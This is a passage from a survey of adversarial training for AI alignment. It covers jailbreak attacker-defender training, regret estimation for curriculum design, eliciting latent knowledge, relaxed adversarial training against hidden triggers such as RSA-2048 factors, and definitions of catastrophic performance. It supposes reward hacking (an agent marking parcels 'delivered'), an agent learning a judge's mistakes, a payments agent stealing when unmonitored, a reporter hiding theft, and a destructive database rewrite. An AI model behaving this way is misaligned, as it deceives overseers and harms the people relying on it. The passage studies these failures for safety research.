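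The defender can also forget how to handle attacks that no longer appear in training, much as players can cycle between strategies in matching pennies. DACE addresses both problems. It sorts attacks into 120 types, by the kind of harm and the style of the request, and gives the attacker a bonus for using types that have been rare. Near the end of training, its attacker used 88% of the types, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But its attacks were still concentrated on some types, and by a standard measure of evenness they were spread only slightly more evenly than MAGIC's.

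To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and mixes them into the defender's later training. For each one, it estimates the probability that the attack still works as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f},$$

where s and f count the attack's successes and failures. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so that recent results matter more. A new attack has one success and an estimate of 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to about a half, which is not low enough for the program to discard the attack, since the defender may have refused by luck. A second refusal is enough. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders against attackers from earlier rounds, no attacker succeeded more than 1.9% of the time.

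The sixth attacker remains a serious problem. None of DACE's 120 types describes an attack that unfolds over a conversation, and the defender trained only on single requests. The attacker gets ten attempts at each harmful objective and succeeds if any of them works. DACE reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 50.7% to 37.5%, but with ten attempts the attacker still achieved nearly four in five of its objectives.

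## Does choosing training situations adversarially still work in complex tasks?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prevented goal misgeneralization in small grid worlds. In more complex tasks, exact regret can't be computed, and random sampling may never produce the levels that matter. Researchers have tried regret-based training and alternatives to it in larger mazes, games with long chains of prerequisites, and environments generated by language models. Nearly all of these experiments measured competence, so they show whether an adversary can find useful levels but not whether training on those levels teaches the intended goal.

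### Estimating regret without the best policy

PAIRED estimates the regret of one learner, the protagonist, by comparing its score with that of a second learner, the antagonist. The adversary can distort this estimate. In an early experiment, the adversary applied forces to both learners as they moved. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it pushed the protagonist noticeably harder and made the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their scores then exaggerated how much better the protagonist could have done. The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the two learners apart.

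Many later methods do without the second learner. They use the learner's *value network*, which predicts the return still to come from the current state s. We can write this prediction as V̂(s). *Positive value loss* measures how far an attempt beats the predictions:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Big),\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k).$$

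Here T is the length of the attempt, $r_k$ is the reward at step k, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. *Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the predictions with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the learner has ever had in that level:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\big).$$

This is close to the max-latest estimate that failed in the keys-and-chests world, with predictions in place of the average score.

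Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that a hard level is one where attempts go worse than predicted. Their *maximised negative advantage* (MNA) starts from a running estimate of the return, made i steps after step t:

$$Q_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k=t}^{t+i-1}\gamma^{k-t}r_k+\gamma^i\hat V(s_{t+i}),\qquad G_t^{(n)}=\max_{0\le i\le n}Q_t^{(i)}-Q_t^{(n)}.$$

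G is the gap between the most optimistic estimate so far and the latest one. MNA averages this gap over n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, and over all steps of the attempt. The value network may be too optimistic about an impossible level, so MNA is set to zero for any level the learner has never solved.

These scores can misrank levels. Suppose a mouse usually runs to the corner, each attempt involves one decision, the cheese is worth one point, there is no discounting and λ is close to 1. The value network correctly predicts 0.5 for a winding maze that the mouse solves half the time, but still predicts 0.9 for two mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

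| Maze | Cheese found | Prediction | True regret | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winding | 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes found by luck | 10% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never found | 0% | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |

Positive value loss and MaxMC both rank the winding maze first, although it has the lowest true regret. MNA correctly ranks the second maze above it. But all three scores miss the last maze, as the max-latest estimate would, because they can't distinguish it from an unsolvable maze.

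Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found similar misranking in a simulated robot that navigates by measuring distances to nearby obstacles. They sorted 2,500 levels by how often the robot solved them. MaxMC did not pick out the levels the robot solved only sometimes, and its scores tended to be slightly higher for levels the robot solved more often. Positive value loss was a little better but very noisy. The researchers suspect that the value network predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. When they scored levels by the robot's actual failure rate, using only solvable levels, training worked about as well as the best method they tried. This suggests that the problem is inaccurate regret estimates, not the idea of training on high-regret levels.

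Mead and colleagues compared three estimates of regret in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent must first fetch a key. Few random mazes required the key, but all the test mazes did. Agents trained with level replay solved 3% of the test mazes when replay used positive value loss, 29% when it used MaxMC and 84% when it used MNA. Agents trained on random mazes solved 52%, so choosing mazes by a bad estimate of regret was worse than choosing them at random.

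The ranking changed in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, where MaxMC did better than MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are probably hard already, so Mead and colleagues suggest that a score for finding unusually hard levels is less useful there.

### Rewarding a level generator more often

Level replay can only pick from the levels that random sampling produces. A trained generator could build rare levels directly, but it has to make dozens of choices before the learner starts and then gets a single reward for all of them. That makes it hard to tell whether the door, the key or one of the walls made the level difficult. In the mazes with keys, agents trained with such a generator solved only 8% of the tests.

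Mead and colleagues' method, *DEGen* (Dynamic Environment Generation), builds the maze while the agent explores it:

1. The agent looks at the five-by-five block of squares in front of it.
2. The generator fills in any of those squares that are still blank.
3. The agent moves, which may bring new blank squares into view.
4. For each choice, the generator earns the part of the agent's MNA score that falls between that choice and the next one.

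If a locked door worsens the agent's prospects, the generator gets a reward soon after placing it. The generator also makes no choices about parts of the maze the agent never visits.

The next table gives the share of test mazes solved after training in mazes of three sizes. All three methods used MNA, and the test mazes stayed the same.

| Size of training mazes | Level replay | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
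| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

DEGen has a clear advantage only in the largest mazes, and it takes about four times as long to train. Every agent in the comparison trained for the same number of updates, so level replay might close some of the gap if it had as much computing time as DEGen.

DEGen also needs an agent that sees its environment a little at a time, and a program that knows which part of the level each view shows. Matching views to parts of the level is simple in a grid but not in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot. Mead and colleagues suggest using a *world model*, a network that generates the agent's observations directly. Partial views also hide information, which can leave regret that no policy can remove.

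### When regret cannot fall any further

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how regret that the agent can't reduce can stop learning. In its example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes worth 0.9. Regret there never exceeds 0.9, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn.

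An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps presenting T-mazes, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. The agent may never practise in ordinary mazes. It could fail all of them and still satisfy minimax regret, since its largest regret would remain 1.

Beukman and colleagues refine the rule by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Train the agent and the adversary until neither can gain by changing strategy.
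2. Set aside the levels that the adversary used, and freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them.
3. Play again on the remaining levels, where the agent may change its behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until every level has been set aside.

The agent's largest regret over all levels stays as low as before, because its behaviour in the levels set aside doesn't change. The largest regret over the remaining levels can't rise either, since the agent can always keep its old policy. In the example, the second round consists of ordinary mazes, and the agent learns to solve them.

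Behavior fixed in earlier rounds can still limit the agent later. If an ordinary maze initially looks exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to behave as it would in the T-maze until it sees a difference. The algorithm also requires each round to reach equilibrium before the next begins, which is hard to check, so Beukman and colleagues train for a fixed number of steps. In tests with a lot of unavoidable regret, the algorithm clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training, even though both methods used exact regret.

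The refinement should also help with unintended goals. In the earlier example of cheese in closed boxes, a second round would stop the mouse from running to the empty corner in ordinary mazes, wherever it can tell the two kinds of maze apart. But the experiments tested whether agents kept improving, not which goal they had learned.

### Do half-solved levels teach more?

Rutherford and colleagues propose giving up on regret and training on levels that the agent solves only some of the time. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, they define a level's *learnability* as

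$$p\,(1-p).$$

Learnability is the agent's success rate, which is its chance of a success to learn from, multiplied by its failure rate, which is its room for improvement. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Their method, Sampling for Learnability, runs the current policy on random levels, typically 5,000, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from these 1,000 and half are new random ones. To test robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again, because it may have done badly the first time by bad luck. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels. They also did better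 on their worst levels in ordinary mazes.

The method needs many extra test runs, applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and relies on random sampling to produce useful levels. In Mead and colleagues' mazes with keys, it solved 68% of the tests, more than random training but less than level replay with MNA.

Learnability is also a poor guide to unintended goals. In the table of mazes above, it is 0.25 for the winding maze, 0.09 for the maze where the mouse occasionally finds the cheese, and 0 for the one where it never does. True regret ranks them in the opposite order. A learner with the wrong goal may consistently fail the levels that would correct it, and consistent failure gets the same learnability score as mastery.

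It doesn't solve the problem of stalling either. An agent that turns left or right at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze keeps the maximum score indefinitely. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) point out this weakness in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* and suggest also measuring how quickly the success rate is changing, which would be zero for this agent.

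### Changing the task as well as the level

Later studies have not settled on either objective. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) still uses regret, estimated with MaxMC. Its method, ATLAS, chooses an instruction and a maze together. One instruction is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A small state machine tracks each step so that the agent gets its reward only at the end.

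When the program drew instructions and mazes independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since many instructions mentioned objects that weren't in the maze. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while agents trained with regret-based methods did well. When instructions could mention only objects in the maze, 83.4% of pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs solved about 92% of the tests, as many as those trained with regret-based methods. Most of the benefit of regret in this setting therefore came from filtering out impossible problems. MaxMC helps with this because it prefers levels that the agent has already solved. The tests measured only how many problems the agents solved.

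Mitsides and colleagues chose learnability for their method, DiCode. It uses a language model with 235 billion parameters to write new levels based on Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through underground floors. A separate, much smaller network is the agent that plays these levels. The language model gets a description of an earlier level and the agent's success rates, then writes code for a new one. In the new level, the language model can give the agent better equipment, weaken the monsters or change the goal.

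The agent trained with DiCode had an average return of 48.6 in the ordinary game. The best alternative, plain reinforcement learning on the ordinary game, averaged 41.6, so neither level replay nor Sampling for Learnability improved on training without an adversary. DiCode's advantage disappeared when the language model wasn't given information about the agent's performance (41.1), and mostly disappeared when the model could change only the goals and not the worlds (42.8).

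Mitsides and colleagues tested for competence, but while building the system they found that agents had learned an unintended goal. Craftax gives many small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and agents pursued these instead of the level's goal. The language model then couldn't tell whether a level was too hard or the agent was ignoring the level's goal, so it chose the next levels poorly. The researchers fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's current return in the ordinary game. This works when the designer can state each level's goal in code. A teacher that receives only success rates would make a level easier even when the agent was failing because it ignored the goal.

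*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) returns to the simplest objective, rewarding the teacher whenever the student does badly. The teacher picks from a fixed list of tasks, so it can't build impossible ones. A warm-up period and a bonus for varying the tasks keep training stable. Students learned a navigation task faster with this method than with competing ones, but the tests measured whether they succeeded, not which goals they had learned.

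### Environments for language-model agents

Developers can also train a language model in environments that it designs itself. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to plan routes for several characters on a grid with holes. After each round of training, the model read a summary of its failures and set the mix of map sizes, holes and conflicts for the next round. On maps with three characters, it produced valid plans 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% after training on a fixed, randomly chosen mix.

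This method optimises neither regret nor a difficulty score. Its summary lists failures by type, such as collisions or falls into holes. A summary like this could reveal an unintended goal only if somebody had already thought to include a category for it. Chen and colleagues tested only whether the plans were valid and as short as possible.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) comes closest to applying regret to language models. One model writes an environment as a Python program, along with a hint, and then tries to solve it 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is the average reward with the hint minus the average without it. In one environment, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, so the regret was 0.35. If the model has mastered an environment or the environment is impossible, the hint makes little difference and the regret is close to zero.

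Regret contributes at most 0.4 to the designer's reward, while a difficulty score contributes up to 0.6. The designer receives the full 0.6 for any environment that the model wins 40–60% of the time, even if the hint is useless.

The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters. Training it in games that it wrote raised its average score from 50.2 to 58.3 on eight tests, all of competence, in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. The best fixed set of environments gave a score of 53.0. When the model designing the environments had no documents to draw on, a measure of their variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04.

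A hint can tell an agent something it doesn't know, but it can't give the agent the intended goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner will still run there when a hint reveals where the cheese is, so its estimated regret is zero. A language model may be more likely to act on a hint, but if the hint doesn't change the model's goal, the estimate still won't reveal that the goal is wrong.

The model also writes the code that decides whether it has succeeded. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-generated training, lists errors in environments and reward hacking among the main risks. SPADE checks that each program runs and, for environments with software tools, that some tool can meet every success criterion. Neither check shows that the criterion is right. If the model writes a delivery environment that checks only whether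 parcels are marked "delivered", an agent that marks them all has zero regret under the written reward, no matter how many parcels are missing.

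## What can go wrong even if the learner withstands every adversary in training?

The learner may do serious harm even if training has solved the game exactly, so that no other policy has lower worst-case regret over the adversary's choices. That guarantee covers only the cases in the uncertainty set, and only regret as measured by the judge's scores.

### The real case is missing from the set

Suppose a mouse is trained against an adversary that can put the cheese on any square of any maze. If the cheese is always yellow, a mouse with no regret in any of these mazes may have learned to look for yellow things instead of cheese. The adversary can move the cheese but not change its color, so looking for yellow things never causes regret during training. After release, a mouse that learned this would run past white cheese to reach a yellow sponge.

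Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every condition available in training. The goals may still diverge badly under other conditions. If they do, and training can return any agent that is optimal in training, it may return one with the wrong goal. A more skilful adversary doesn't help, because none of the conditions it can choose distinguishes the two goals.

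Average regret stays small if most situations after release are in the set. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the learner's regret is at most ε in every level in the set, and a share u of situations after release fall outside it, then the average regret is at most (1 − u)ε + u. With ε = 0.01 and u = 5%, this bound is about 0.06, six times the bound for levels in the set. The calculation assumes that no failure lowers the return by more than 1, which is reasonable for missing a piece of cheese but not for every mistake an AI system could make.

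Designers can enlarge the set of reward functions, but it can become too large to be useful. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the set contains one reward function that gives a point for going left and another that deducts a point for it. An agent that goes left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p under the first and p under the second, so it minimizes its maximum regret by going left half the time. If the set includes every conceivable goal, the designer's instructions no longer influence the agent.

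### The judge is wrong where the adversary looks

Suppose the courier firm scores its drivers with a program that checks photographs of doorsteps. In 999 of every 1,000 training deliveries, the customer is at home and the program scores the driver correctly. In the other one, nobody answers and it is raining. The driver can either come back later or leave the parcel on the step and photograph it before it gets wet. The program gives full marks for a photograph of a dry parcel and takes off half a point for a late delivery.

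| Policy | At home, program's score | At home, true return | Nobody home, program's score | Nobody home, true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come back later | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave it on the step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In ordinary training, leaving parcels on the step raises the average score by only 0.0005 points, so a process that accepts any policy scoring within 0.01 of the best may end with either one. An adversary that maximises regret measured by the program's scores finds a regret of 0.5 in the rainy deliveries and keeps presenting them until the driver leaves every parcel on the step. The measured regret is then zero in both levels and the game is solved, but the true regret in the rain is 1 because the driver has learned the program's mistake.

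If the program's score is within e of the true return for every policy in every level, the true regret is at most the measured regret plus 2e, because the program may score the best policy up to e too low and the learner's policy up to e too high. In this example e is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the program's average error on the driver who leaves parcels outside is only 0.001 in training. Average accuracy may be enough for ordinary training, but training with a regret-based adversary requires the program to be accurate in the worst case.

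Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If the program misread one photograph in ten at random, good deliveries would still score best on average. Friedl and colleagues, who study agents that answer questions, call a judge's mistakes *learnable* if the agent's best guess at the judge's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. They prove, under some technical conditions, that if a judge makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in training gives the answers the judge believes instead of the ones the agent believes.

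The adversary can also help people find such mistakes if they look early enough. While the driver still comes back later, the rainy deliveries have the highest measured regret, and anyone who reads a few of them will see that the program scores soaked parcels higher. Once the driver has adapted, these deliveries have zero measured regret and no longer stand out.

### Some situations are too dangerous to stage

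Suppose a firm wants to know whether the AI agent that handles its payments would steal if all monitoring failed. Turning off the monitoring would put real money at risk. The firm could build a mock bank, but a capable agent may recognise it as a test. Another option is to train on predictions:

1. A second model predicts what the agent would do with real accounts and no monitoring.
2. A classifier reads the prediction and flags any theft.
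3. Training penalises the agent for flagged behaviour, and the process repeats.

The classifier's only input is the prediction. If the predictor describes thefts as ordinary transfers, the agent learns to behave in ways that lead to innocent-looking predictions, whether or not it would steal. The firm can compare predictions with real behaviour in safe situations, but it built the predictor for situations where it can't. It therefore needs a predictor whose output accurately reflects the information it has, even when nobody can check.

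Getting a model to do this is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest the nonprofit ran in early 2022, illustrate it with a diamond in a room monitored by a camera. An AI system predicts what will happen in the room, and a second component, the *reporter*, answers people's questions about it. The reporter could be a *direct translator*, which answers from the system's internal picture of the room, or a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to show it still in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that all is well. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and people can label only those cases for training.

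The contest drew 197 proposals, and the Alignment Research Center described counterexamples to the main kinds. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes, since the human simulator gives the same answer for a hacked camera as for a working one if the footage looks the same. But a bad reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that fit the footage.

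The payments firm's problem is narrower than ELK, because the firm needs honest answers only about what its agent would do. The counterexamples are also worst cases, and *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest's announcement, says these "may or may not come up in practice". Training on predictions might therefore work, but nobody knows how to guarantee it.

### Describing a situation instead of producing it

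An adversary cannot produce some situations, even in a simulation. A model could behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No adversary can write that input today, but someone may publish the factors after the model's release. This example comes from Paul Christiano and appears in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Hubinger also considers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a trigger. In 2019, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not even show that the trigger was possible.

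Christiano's solution is to make the adversary's task easier. Instead of writing the input, the adversary describes a class of inputs, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer then estimates two probabilities, and training penalises the model by their product:

$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha).$$

Here P(α) is the probability that an input after release belongs to the class α. If the overseer expects one input in 10,000 to contain the factors and thinks the model would then misbehave half the time, the penalty is the product of these two probabilities, 0.00005. The adversary looks for the class with the largest product. Honest mistakes and doing nothing count as acceptable, so the penalty applies only to inexcusable behaviour.

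This moves most of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer. The adversary could name the class of all inputs, and the overseer would then have to estimate the model's overall chance of misbehaving. Hubinger's overseer is a person assisted by the model itself or by an earlier version that people already trust. The earlier version is an option because a model that has gone wrong can't be relied on to report it.

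Testing can't supply these estimates. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n inputs in training and will meet m more of the same kind. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one unacceptable act is m/(m + n + 1). After a million inputs without a failure, this is about 1% for the next 10,000 inputs and 50% for the next million. The formula doesn't apply to a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present, because inputs with the trigger are not of the same kind as the training inputs.

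### What the overseer would have to see

The overseer therefore has to look inside the model. Hubinger wants interpretability tools to show what information about the world the model has learned, which conditions its decisions depend on, and what it would do in situations that nobody can create. If the model searches among possible plans, the tools should also show what it is searching for. The overseer needs more information about these aspects of the model than the model itself has.

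An overseer that can't understand a model should assume the model might misbehave and penalise it. This default is safe, but training can then succeed only if some capable model is also transparent enough to reassure the overseer. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a related plan in which no person has to understand the model. An algorithm would calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a formal description of the network's structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three events' probabilities separately would take about three million. But the algorithm has to be right about the structure. If the three events always happen together,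 the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

So far, such methods work only on very simple networks. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), an algorithm estimated the average output of networks with four hidden layers without running them. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated the probabilities of events a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%. But these networks had random weights, and trained networks are much harder. According to the center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, just matching sampling on most of the larger models, one of which has 432 parameters, would be a major breakthrough.

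Other methods can estimate how likely rare events are in much larger models, but only by making the events happen. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a language model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then correct for the change. They tested this on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters and more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. The method measures how often an event occurs by chance when the model generates output, so it would not reveal behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger in the input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study methods that search for inputs that produce a rare output, but no practical search would find a trigger that contains the factors of RSA-2048.

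### Does the impossibility theorem rule this out?

Friedl and colleagues also prove a theorem about judges that make no mistakes in training. It rests on four main assumptions:

- Feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour and on facts that the developers can observe.
- Training is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables.
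- The judge is always right in training but wrong in at least one situation outside it.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that gives the answers the judge would believe instead of honest ones. The optimal answers in training are the same whether the goal is to say what is most likely true or what the judge will believe, so the environment doesn't determine which goal the agent learns.

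An adversary can add situations to training, but the theorem still applies as long as the judge would be wrong in any situation left out. Dropping the assumption of shared variables wouldn't help either, because a shared description of the world makes honesty easier to define and check.

The assumption of indifference is easier to question. Brown and Young's experiments with coloured shapes showed that real training favours some goals over others. The theorem rules out certainty that training will succeed, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular run will fail. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) relies on the possibility of success without a guarantee. It proposes training a model under judges of varying quality, telling it each time how good the judge is, and then asking it after release to answer as if for an ideal judge. The model might respond with the truth, or with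 what an unusually careful person would believe.

Relaxed adversarial training avoids the first assumption because its penalty depends on the model's internals as well as its behaviour, so two agents that behave identically can receive different penalties. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback as future work.

But the problem returns if the interpretability tools can't distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one, because training again rewards both equally. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to proposals for recognising a human simulator by its internal structure, since a scrambled version of the simulator could give the same answers without being detected.

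Training against a tool also encourages such failures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one that only inspects the system. Developers could therefore keep one tool out of training and use it only for a final check. But if they retrain every model that fails until one passes, they are selecting for models that pass that tool's check too.

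### When regret is the wrong measure

Even with a complete set and a perfect judge, a policy with low regret can still be disastrous. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, so a large regret may mean that the learner missed an opportunity or that it destroyed something valuable.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The *baseline value*, V₀, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution over histories that has the shortest computer program, drawn independently of the true reward function. An expected return V is *η-catastrophic* if

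$$V\le \eta V_\perp+(1-\eta)V_0,$$

where η lies between 0 and 1. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the return slightly below the baseline, so η is close to 0. At η = 1, everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one is gone.

In their example from Minecraft, a game of building with blocks, a player has spent a long time building a city. The baseline is the city as the player would keep improving it, and the orthogonal value is roughly that of a world of random blocks. The worst case is even lower. For a designer with a phobia of spiders, it might be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. An agent with an unrelated goal might tear down the city for materials but would be unlikely to build spiders, so it would score far above the worst case even though it had destroyed everything the player cared about.

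They calculate both values for a simple grid in which people gradually move towards a good square. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from the progress they would still make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

An invented example shows what this means for minimax regret. The courier firm asks an agent to reorganise its customer database, which is worth 60 points as it stands and 20 if its contents are arbitrary. The agent can't tell whether a backup exists. With a backup, a complete rewrite raises the value to 100. Without one, the rewrite destroys most of the records and leaves 26 points, while the best policy would make small repairs that add 5 points.

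| Policy | Return, backup | Return, no backup | Largest regret | Worst change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Rewrite | 100 | 26 | 39 | −34 |

Given only these two policies, an agent using minimax regret chooses the rewrite, because a missed gain of 40 is larger than a shortfall of 39. If the agent may randomise, it still rewrites the database 47% of the time. Yet doing nothing leaves the firm no worse off, while a rewrite without a backup takes the firm 85% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

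Maximin does better here, since the lowest return is 60 for doing nothing and 26 for the rewrite. But if the adversary can also choose a corrupted database that is worth 10 points whatever the agent does, both options have a lowest return of 10, and maximin no longer favours doing nothing. An unsolvable maze has the same effect. An agent that maximises the worst change from the baseline would do nothing in either case. Max-min training against correlated proxies works in a similar way, with a reference policy as its baseline.

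Marklund and colleagues define what counts as catastrophic but don't give a training method. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a distribution, and their argument that simple distributions are catastrophic in Minecraft is informal. Their definition also averages over everything the designer is unsure about. If only 1% of databases lack a backup, the rewrite has an expected return of 99.26, well above the baseline. It therefore isn't catastrophic by their definition, even though one firm in a hundred loses most of its records. To rule out that loss, a designer would have to compare the agent with the baseline separately in each situation.
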